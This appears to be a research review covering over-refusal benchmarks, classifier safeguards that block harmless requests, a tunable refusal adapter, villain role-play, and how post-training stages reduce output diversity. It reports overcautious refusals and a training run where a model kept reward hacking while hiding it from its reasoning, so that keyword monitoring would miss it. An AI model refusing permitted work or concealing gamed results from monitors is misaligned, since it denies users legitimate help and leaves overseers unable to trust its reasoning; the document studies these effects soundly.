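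Over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One example is a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Because these prompts are deliberately difficult, a model that refuses 10% of them will probably refuse far fewer ordinary requests. The benchmarks are therefore better for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating how often it refuses in everyday use. They also require a separate set of harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect over-refusal score.

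For the newest Claude models, most published figures cover separate classifiers rather than trained refusals. These classifiers detect risky topics and can intervene regardless of what the model would have written. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that some queries to Fable 5 go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

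Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, and it expects to keep blocking some harmless uses.

None of this gives the percentage in the invented case. A trigger rate includes both correct and mistaken interventions, and separating them would require knowing the share of harmful sessions. The system card also counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block it. The August change left virology and toxicology off limits, so a virologist with a legitimate question could have the answer blocked without it counting as a false positive.

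### A refusal setting that a provider can adjust

Training usually fixes one balance between the two errors for every user. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built a small add-on whose strength a provider can change while the model is in use, which let them measure the trade-off directly.

They adapted the method that Kutasov and colleagues used for Claude. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution, and a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical guidance. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one add-on on each set without changing the model's own weights. They then subtracted the second from the first, to remove whatever came from the style of the synthetic text, and added the difference to the model:

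new weights = W + α(Δ_constitution − Δ_control)

W is the original weights, each Δ is the change learned from one set of texts, and α is the strength. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. A second version of the add-on alters the model's internal activations instead of its weights. None of the training texts contained a harmful request.

Most of the tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. At the standard strength, α = 1, the adapters raised the share of multi-turn attacks that the model withstood by about 30 percentage points. They also raised refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard by roughly 10 to 18 points. A partial refusal counted as half, so a ten-point rise could mean the model fully refused one more prompt in ten or partially refused one more in five. Scores on coding and tool use also fell, while those on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

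Changing α traded resistance to attacks against willingness to answer harmless requests fairly smoothly, but the tradeoff differed between methods. Lowet and Kurzeja compared their adapters with a simpler technique that pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with refusing. At its best setting, this technique raised mistaken refusals by a similar amount but improved resistance to attacks over several turns less than a third as much. The adapter trained only on the careful-work handbook made the model refuse less and resist attacks less well. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar accidental loosening with open preference data.

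An adjustable setting is most useful when a provider can apply it selectively. If a model refused 20% of the harmless requests among the million in the example above, more than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. If the provider instead raised the strength only in sessions that a monitor had flagged, and half the requests in those sessions were harmful, about 17% of refusals there would be mistakes at the same error rates. Lowet and Kurzeja propose this kind of use, but they tested models of at most eight billion parameters and did not compare the adapters with training the whole model on the constitution. The effects were also somewhat smaller and less consistent in the other three model families.

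### Villains and other legitimate work

Over-refusal tests don't detect when a model accepts a task and then does it badly. Dark fiction is a good place to look for this. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading chat models to play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each prompt contained a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. An AI judge deducted points whenever the performance departed from the character.

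Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers try to outmanoeuvre each other. Claude Opus 4.1 did not refuse to write it, but made the villains much less cunning by turning the scene into a shouting match with shoving. GLM-4.6, the best model at villains, wrote a guarded exchange of hints and provocations.

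Yi and colleagues blame safety training because models did worst with traits it discourages, such as deceit and selfishness. The explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. They tested only finished chat models, without a base model or a matched version that had skipped safety training. They also judged by reputation which models were strongly safety-trained, and the results fit that reputation only loosely. Qwen3-Max was the worst at villains, scoring below every Claude model. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 also had larger drops in score from flawed but good characters to egoists than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 did.

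Some of the detailed scores don't fit the theory well. Loyalty incurred an average penalty of 3.43 even in paragons, more than the 3.33 for cruelty in villains. The largest drop in scores also came when characters became selfish, before they became malicious. Training a model to be agreeable and helpful could produce that pattern as easily as training it to avoid harm. Manipulative characters may just be harder to write, since the writer has to keep track of what each person knows and wants. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection Yi and colleagues drew on, so models may have had fewer examples to learn from. A stronger test would give the same villains to a pair of models like OpenAI's, identical except for their safety training.

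Anthropic's releases allow almost as clean a comparison, of classifiers rather than training. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and version 5.2 keeps this arrangement (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for version 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Since both products use the same weights, training can't explain the gap.

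Users can easily mistake the effect of a classifier for a change in the model itself. In July, many were convinced that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, outside testing showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### When a model stops mentioning what it does

Penalising a statement does not necessarily suppress the behaviour it describes. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the dispatcher could still recite its Charter after it had largely stopped following it. A model can also stop mentioning a behaviour but continue it.

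*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from the MATS training programme, describes experiments on simple artificial tasks. The researchers penalised a model when its answer mentioned that it had used a certain form of cheating. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, even though the penalty applied only to the answer.

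*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well. Taking a shortcut, often called reward hacking, means earning the reward without properly doing the task. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

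During training, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, with hacking-related terms becoming 61% less frequent in its reasoning. But it did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from 11 to about 46. Anyone who searched the reasoning for hacking-related terms would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

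In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop discussing shortcuts, but not that it made the model take more of them. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, where an open admission of cheating helps people detect it.

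## Measuring how much variety was lost

To measure lost variety, researchers choose prompts with several valid answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", sample many answers to each from a model, and score how much the answers differ. The score means little without a comparison. To show that training removed variety, a study must compare the trained model with the model it started from, under the same settings. It needs people's answers to the same prompts to show that a model's answers vary less than people's.

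### Sampling settings

The most important setting is the temperature, T. The sampling software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely. At T = 0.5, for example, a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31. Many tests also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and so removes some rare answers.

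Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their Olmo 3 models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison fair, but the base model would probably have produced even more varied stories at 1.0.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked an aligned model 790 factual questions ten times each. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. Raising the temperature to 1.5 recovered very little variety, lowering this share only to 38%, while at a temperature of 0.3 it was 62%. With only three answers per question, the share was 46%, because small samples miss less common answers. In a separate comparison, the share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. Many of these questions have one correct answer, so some of the agreement is desirable.

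### What counts as different

Variety in wording is the easiest kind to measure. A program counts the different words and short phrases in a set of answers, usually with a correction for length.

Researchers measure variety in meaning with an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for near-paraphrases and close to 0 for unrelated texts. One minus the average similarity across pairs of texts gives a diversity score.

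Measures of logical variety use a classifier to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and a set of sentences scores as more varied if it contains more contradictions. For example, "The plan worked" and "The plan failed" contradict each other, even though they share a subject and most of their words. Another approach is to group answers that a user would consider equivalent and count the groups.

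These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on creative-writing prompts, variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in its reasoning model, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Two measures of the same thing can also give different results. Liu's 40% came from grouping answers by overlapping word pairs, but grouping the same answers by embeddings gave 79%.

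*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in single tokens from variety in whole answers. A model might write "big" in one answer and "large" in another and still tell the same story each time.

Embeddings can miss a pattern that answers share, such as the same twist in a hundred frog stories. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) instead measures how well a base model predicts each answer from the ones before it. If the answers share a pattern, the later ones become easier to predict. Random gibberish would never become predictable and so would count as varied, so the paper multiplies the score by a measure of how plausible each answer is on its own. On a benchmark of texts written by people, the method told varied sets from repetitive ones with at most 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for an embedding measure.

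### The Vendi score

The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, the similarities go into a K × K matrix with ones on the diagonal, and every entry is divided by K. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_K, add up to one, and the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if every pair has a similarity of zero. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75. A similarity of 0.9 gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of about 1.22.

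Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. At that similarity, two different ideas would score only 1.53 and ten would score about 3.2, so the score is not a literal count of ideas. It is useful for comparing models, as long as the embedding model and the number of answers stay the same.

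### A controlled test of RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled experiment on RLHF itself in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They set β to 0.05 and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

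The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The two models did not differ meaningfully in logical variety, perhaps because good summaries of one post should agree on what it says.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one per post, to see whether the model wrote similarly whatever it was summarising. RLHF reduced this kind of variety too, but only slightly. For comparison, they had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. These were at least as varied across posts, in wording and meaning, as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the loss, and the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

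When they tried the same measures on general instructions, they found no meaningful differences. They suspected that the measures suit short texts and that the RLHF model's longer answers distorted the comparison. They also raised β, expecting to recover some of the SFT model's variety, but variety fell further. The formula for the ideal target predicts the opposite, so it was a poor guide to real training, at least in this case.

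The experiment shows that RLHF can make a model's answers less varied than SFT alone does. It didn't measure any variety lost between the base model and SFT, so we can't use it to work out how much each stage contributed to the total loss. GPT-4, used as the judge, also rated the RLHF model better at its task.

### Tasks with a known right spread

For most open-ended prompts, nobody knows how often each valid answer should appear, but random choices are an exception. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at two model sizes.

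Each version gave 1,500 valid replies to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Every version favoured 7, as people often do, but the base models did so only mildly. The tuned versions' answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread, and Meta's official version answered 7 most of the time. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned versions usually avoided repeats, whereas a truly random sequence of ten such numbers most often contains three.

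Predictability hurts performance in some games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that used their next-move probabilities to choose the best reply. The score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The larger base model scored −15.0 and Meta's tuned version −50.1. In a hide-and-seek game, where perfectly random hiding would score 71.4, the base model scored 51.0 and the tuned version −38.0.

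These are large differences between models with a common origin, but the tuned versions had gone through various mixtures of SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, so the results don't isolate the effect of RLHF. They also show distorted probabilities more than missing ideas, since a model that usually picks 7 can still pick 4. The closest test of ideas was a small poetry contest with human judges, who found the base models' poems the most original and thought the tuned models favoured pleasantness.

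### Comparing models with people

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled about 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them, which agreed with human labels on 79% of new pairs. They then sampled ten answers from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 prompts, at a temperature of 1.

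Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. The smallest models gave the most varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, compared with 3.20 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

Eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to 100 of the prompts, and these were more varied than those of most leading models. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five published samples when asked for the best car to buy in 2023, while the eight people named eight different cars. The eight all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have differed more.

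It is not obvious that a model's answers should vary as much as those of a group of people. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly about cars would probably give the same answer every time, and only a group would give many. They tested no base models, so their results show how little the finished models' answers varied but not whether post-training caused this.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) examines whether a model can stand in for a population of research subjects rather than just one person. It measures conceptual diversity, which is whether the simulated people have different ideas or give noisy versions of the same idea.

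In one task, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The researchers had each model answer as 150 simulated people. If everyone shares the same associations, one person's two choices should differ about as much as the choices of two different people. If people's associations really differ, the gap between people will be larger than the gap within a person. For each word, the score is

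|difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

averaged over the people. Suppose one person's two choices are 10 units apart on a scale of perceived colour difference, while choices by different people are 40 units apart on average. That person contributes 30/√2, or about 21. The average for the real participants was 15.8.

A second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, along with similar questions about American politicians. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

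No model came close to human diversity in these tasks, even when the prompts gave each simulated person an age, home town and job. Models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training. In four of the five pairs of models compared, the preferences came from AI, and three of those four pairs used DPO. The only RLHF pair compared Llama 2 Chat with its base model, so any difference between them also includes the effects of SFT. The study is therefore better evidence about training on AI preferences than about RLHF.

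### Sameness across models

Switching from a model that repeats itself helps only if the new model gives different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and based most of its results on embedding similarity. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

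Some overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of iPhone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues plotted all the models' metaphors about time, they saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues question how much of this is real convergence. The plot compressed the embeddings into two dimensions, which captured only 25–41% of the variation in their replication. They also collected 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the original study's models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The rest included many rarer comparisons, such as thieves. The models hardly look diverse by this measure, but the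 alternatives were already appearing without special prompting.

Their more general objection is that unrelated prompts are a poor baseline. Answers to two unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.1, which makes 0.8 look extreme, but any two sensible answers to the same prompt will share a topic, a language and a rough length. Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.1 figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same prompt used different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

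They also reconsidered a count of how many models produced the 50 most similar answers to each prompt. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model wrote in its own way and about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart, so eight is closer to the result for distinct models.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of people might well favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

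Even proof that models have converged would not show that RLHF caused the convergence. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but list pre-training data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities. Training on other developers' outputs, as in the Amazon recipe, could also make models more alike.

### Variety among good answers

A measure that ignores quality counts a base model's unwanted answers as variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures variety only among answers that are good enough. Karouzos and colleagues report that, by this standard, preference-tuned models keep more variety than their raw scores suggest.

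A tuned model can score higher than a base model on such a measure because more of its outputs are good. If a base model writes 16 stories and four are good, each with a different plot, a user has four distinct good stories to choose from. If a tuned model writes 15 good stories with six plots among them, the user has six, even though the good stories repeat one another more.

NoveltyBench includes a score that combines the two qualities. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another:

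utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier answer. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher, at 2.36. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers but scored only 2.81 because many of them were poor. Gemma 2 2B, another small model, scored highest, at 4.63. The quality ratings came from a reward model, so they may reflect such models' biases towards certain styles.

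For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% on a test of following precise instructions and 38% on a set of short Python problems, so most of the variety lost on the Python problems had been among wrong answers.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment comes from removing irrelevant and unhelpful text and from combining several answers into one. In their comparison, aligned models tended to write longer answers that covered information from several of the base model's answers. For a user who wants to know the arguments about a policy, one answer with five arguments is better than five answers with one each. Combining answers helps less when the user wants a story, since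 a story can have only one ending.

The measured variety of metaphors about time depends heavily on how answers that offer several metaphors are treated. Schaeffer and colleagues found 132 such answers in a set of 750 from 15 newer models. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 when every metaphor in those answers was counted, and 1.86 among the answers that gave only one.

### When sameness is right

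*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into eight types and defines a meaningful difference between answers for each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should always get the same answer, but "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can get many. Answers to a mathematics problem should reach the same solution but can use different methods. Riddles differ meaningfully in creative elements such as theme or structure, and advice differs meaningfully in the views expressed.

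To test these definitions, the researchers showed people 105 pairs of answers and asked whether the two answers in each pair were meaningfully different, without telling them about the eight types. AI judges given the definition for each type had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embeddings, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The test was small, with 15 pairs per type and no mathematics problems, and the AI judges were told which type each prompt belonged to. Still, it suggests that a general measure will often inaccurately measure the differences users care about.

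The appropriate measure also depends on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable measure | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training made a model's answers more alike | Similarity of meaning, or the Vendi score | The same model before that training, with the same settings |
| A model offers fewer ideas than people do | Number of meaningfully different answers | Many people's answers to the same prompts |
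| Users have fewer useful options | Number of different answers that are good enough | The earlier model, with the same quality standard |
| A model can't stand in for a population | Differences within and between simulated people | Real participants |
| Different models share the same ideas | Labels for the idea in each answer | Different ideas on the same prompt, and people's answers |
| A model is bad at choosing at random | Distance from the correct probabilities | Truly random choices |

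### Text that people write with a model

A model with less varied output could also make what people write with its help more alike. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more similar to one another than essays written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The difference came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone.

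The comparison with GPT-3 is stronger evidence about feedback training than a comparison with unaided writers would be, although the two models differed in more than their use of human feedback. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderson and colleagues that similarly found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct in meaning. A writer would find this hard to notice, because each essay can be good on its own and the similarity appears only when someone compares essays by different people.

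## Finding which training stage caused the loss

In 2022, a researcher writing as janus reported in the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that followed instructions, gave nearly the same answer every time it was asked "Are bugs real?" It replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF".

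OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. In a later correction, janus recalled discussing the model's habits with dozens of people over several months without anyone questioning the assumption that OpenAI had used RLHF. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had trained it with SFT on examples written by people and on model outputs that people had scored highly. OpenAI did not optimise it against a reward model, but human preferences may still have narrowed the range of what the model wrote, because people's scores determined which of those outputs it learned to imitate.

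The next version, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, compared it with text-davinci-002 and a base model. They found that text-davinci-003 did not favour 97, and across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The post also got a model's history wrong at first, using davinci as the base model until commenters pointed out that both tuned models came from code-davinci-002.

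Four prompts that each ask for a single number are a weak test of variety in general. One commenter objected that a model could have many options for each next word and still end every story with a wedding party. In the correction, janus cites that ending as an apparent effect of RLHF. The comparison also cast doubt on one of janus's story examples. In a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave early. When the Conjecture researchers gave davinci part of the same story, at a low temperature, the narrator left in six of ten completions.

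To attribute a loss to one training stage, a researcher needs checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after that stage, and needs to know what training happened between them. Some studies draw conclusions without these checkpoints. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with ten by its official instruction-tuned version. The base model used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned model used none in about 9,200. The paper attributes the difference to RLHF, but it didn't test an SFT-only version, so SFT could equally be responsible.

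### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

The Olmo 3 family allows a better test because its developer released the training data as well as the checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, all with about seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics, programming and questions about contested values. The results below are for variety in meaning.

The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think line produces a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly, and its SFT examples come from more sources, including three GPT models. Both lines then go through DPO and RLVR. The third line, RL-Zero, has six versions that go straight from the base model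 to RLVR.

The table gives the share of the base model's variety that was left after each stage.

| Line and tasks | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |
| Think, creative writing | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Instruct, creative writing | 51% | 42% | 37% |
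| RL-Zero, creative writing | No SFT | No DPO | About 100% |

Averaged over all tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and 4% at DPO, while the Instruct line lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. In their account, Think's examples came from only two models, so it had already learned a narrow range of answers before DPO and had little variety left to lose.

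The loss at each stage varied between tasks. On stories, SFT caused most of the loss in both lines. Some of that loss was probably welcome, because part of the lost variety came from replies that weren't stories. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Instruct lost 20% of the base model's variety at SFT and 53% at DPO.

The Instruct figures are also harder to interpret because this line began SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which retained only 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct's own SFT raised that to 62%, and it then fell to 39% and 34%. The experiment doesn't show how much variety Instruct's data would have removed if the line had started from the base model.

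The rise from 38% to 62% is good evidence that the training method alone does not determine the effect on variety, since SFT reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. It is less clear which property of the data mattered, because the second dataset had more sources, left out the written reasoning, and added examples of calling software functions. The two lines also used different preference pairs for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues mostly say that the timing of the loss "co-varies" with the data, but in their abstract they claim more strongly that the data determine it.

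Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that the data affect when variety disappears but not how much is left at the end, because the Think and Instruct lines finish at a similar level. This may not hold for other recipes, since two lines that share an SFT checkpoint and draw their DPO prompts from the same pool could easily end up alike. They also blame Think's narrow data for its 78% loss of variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, but Instruct lost 78% there too, which weakens that explanation.

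The RL-Zero results suggest that RLVR on its own removes little variety. However, these versions also improved less, solving 50–61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The RL-Zero versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but some losses were large. The version trained on general tasks kept only 49% on a set of everyday instructions. In the Instruct line, RLVR removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. None of these RLVR stages used a KL penalty, so the comparison cannot show whether the penalty would have helped.

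### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone. For example, if training lowers the variety score for all answers from 0.30 to 0.10 and the score for correct ones from 0.20 to 0.10, the second drop is half as large as the first. Half of the loss is then reduced variety among correct answers, and the other half comes from removing wrong ones.

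In mathematics, the narrowing of correct answers accounted for 57–64% of the loss. On HumanEval, a programming test, it accounted for less than 10%.

On GSM8K, sampling several answers helped the base model much more than it helped Think. The base model was right 56% of the time, and choosing its most common answer out of 16 raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points. Think was right 93% of the time and gained only 0.4 points from the same procedure. All the models solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so post-training mainly made them more reliable on problems the base model could already solve.

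Low variety does more harm when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, choosing the most common answer made every model less accurate.

Other research on reasoning has found a loss of diversity beyond the removal of mistakes. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that as SFT raised the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt, the share it solved at least once in several attempts fell quickly. Further reinforcement learning did not reverse this fall. If SFT had only replaced wrong answers with right ones, the share solved in several attempts could not have fallen.

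Researchers can't divide up the loss in stories this way, because no program can mark a plot as right or wrong. The AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories, but that doesn't show how many of the missing plots were good.

### Switching off the reasoning

The Think models reason in writing before they answer, and this format might itself have made their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. If the format had caused the loss, the answers should have become more varied again.

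They conclude that it did not return on any task, and their scores support this for most tasks. In creative writing, the final Think model's score rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model. On PRISM it rose from 0.091 to 0.102, and on the programming tasks it fell.

Summaries are an exception that the conclusion overlooks:

| Texts summarised | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
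|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

For Reddit posts, nearly all of the lost variety came back when the model could not reason. But the summaries also got much worse, at least for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, so some of the recovered variety may come from bad summaries. The Think models had also never been trained to answer without reasoning. The test is therefore good evidence that the loss of variety in stories does not depend on the reasoning format, but it does not settle what caused the loss in summaries.

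### How much DPO adds

Karouzos and colleagues note that earlier studies traced the loss to different stages: one to DPO in storytelling, another to the reward stage in creative tasks, and a third, by Dang and colleagues, to SFT in reasoning. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in data, tasks and measures.

OLMo 2, an earlier model family from Olmo 3's developer, also has a checkpoint for every stage. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from each checkpoint and applied their measure of how well a base model predicts one answer from the others. On 150 general requests, the average score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT therefore caused about three-quarters of the total loss and DPO about a fifth. On 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, DPO caused about a third of the loss.

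Liu attributes the loss to DPO rather than SFT, after comparing the base model Mistral 7B, an SFT version of it, and Zephyr, which adds DPO to the SFT version. Each model answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times. The average number of distinct answers per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so the drop was almost the same at each stage (0.65 and 0.62).

Liu's conclusion relies more on how often all ten answers to a question fell into a single group. This happened for none of the 200 questions before SFT, three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4%) after DPO. The stages differ in this sample, but only by a few questions, which doesn't justify blaming DPO alone.

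DPO may not always reduce variety. In a second lineage, Tülu 3, the number of distinct answers fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Zephyr and Tülu 3 used the same β, 0.1, so the strength of the penalty does not explain why they differed. They had different preference data, and only Tülu 3 went through RLVR. Without a checkpoint between Tülu 3's DPO and RLVR stages, we can't tell which stage caused the increase.

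The choice of measure also changes which stage looks responsible. In Liu's Zephyr comparison, the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after SFT and to 0.776 after DPO. By this measure DPO had more than twice the effect of SFT, although the two stages had nearly equal effects on the number of distinct answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect variety in single tokens and in whole answers.

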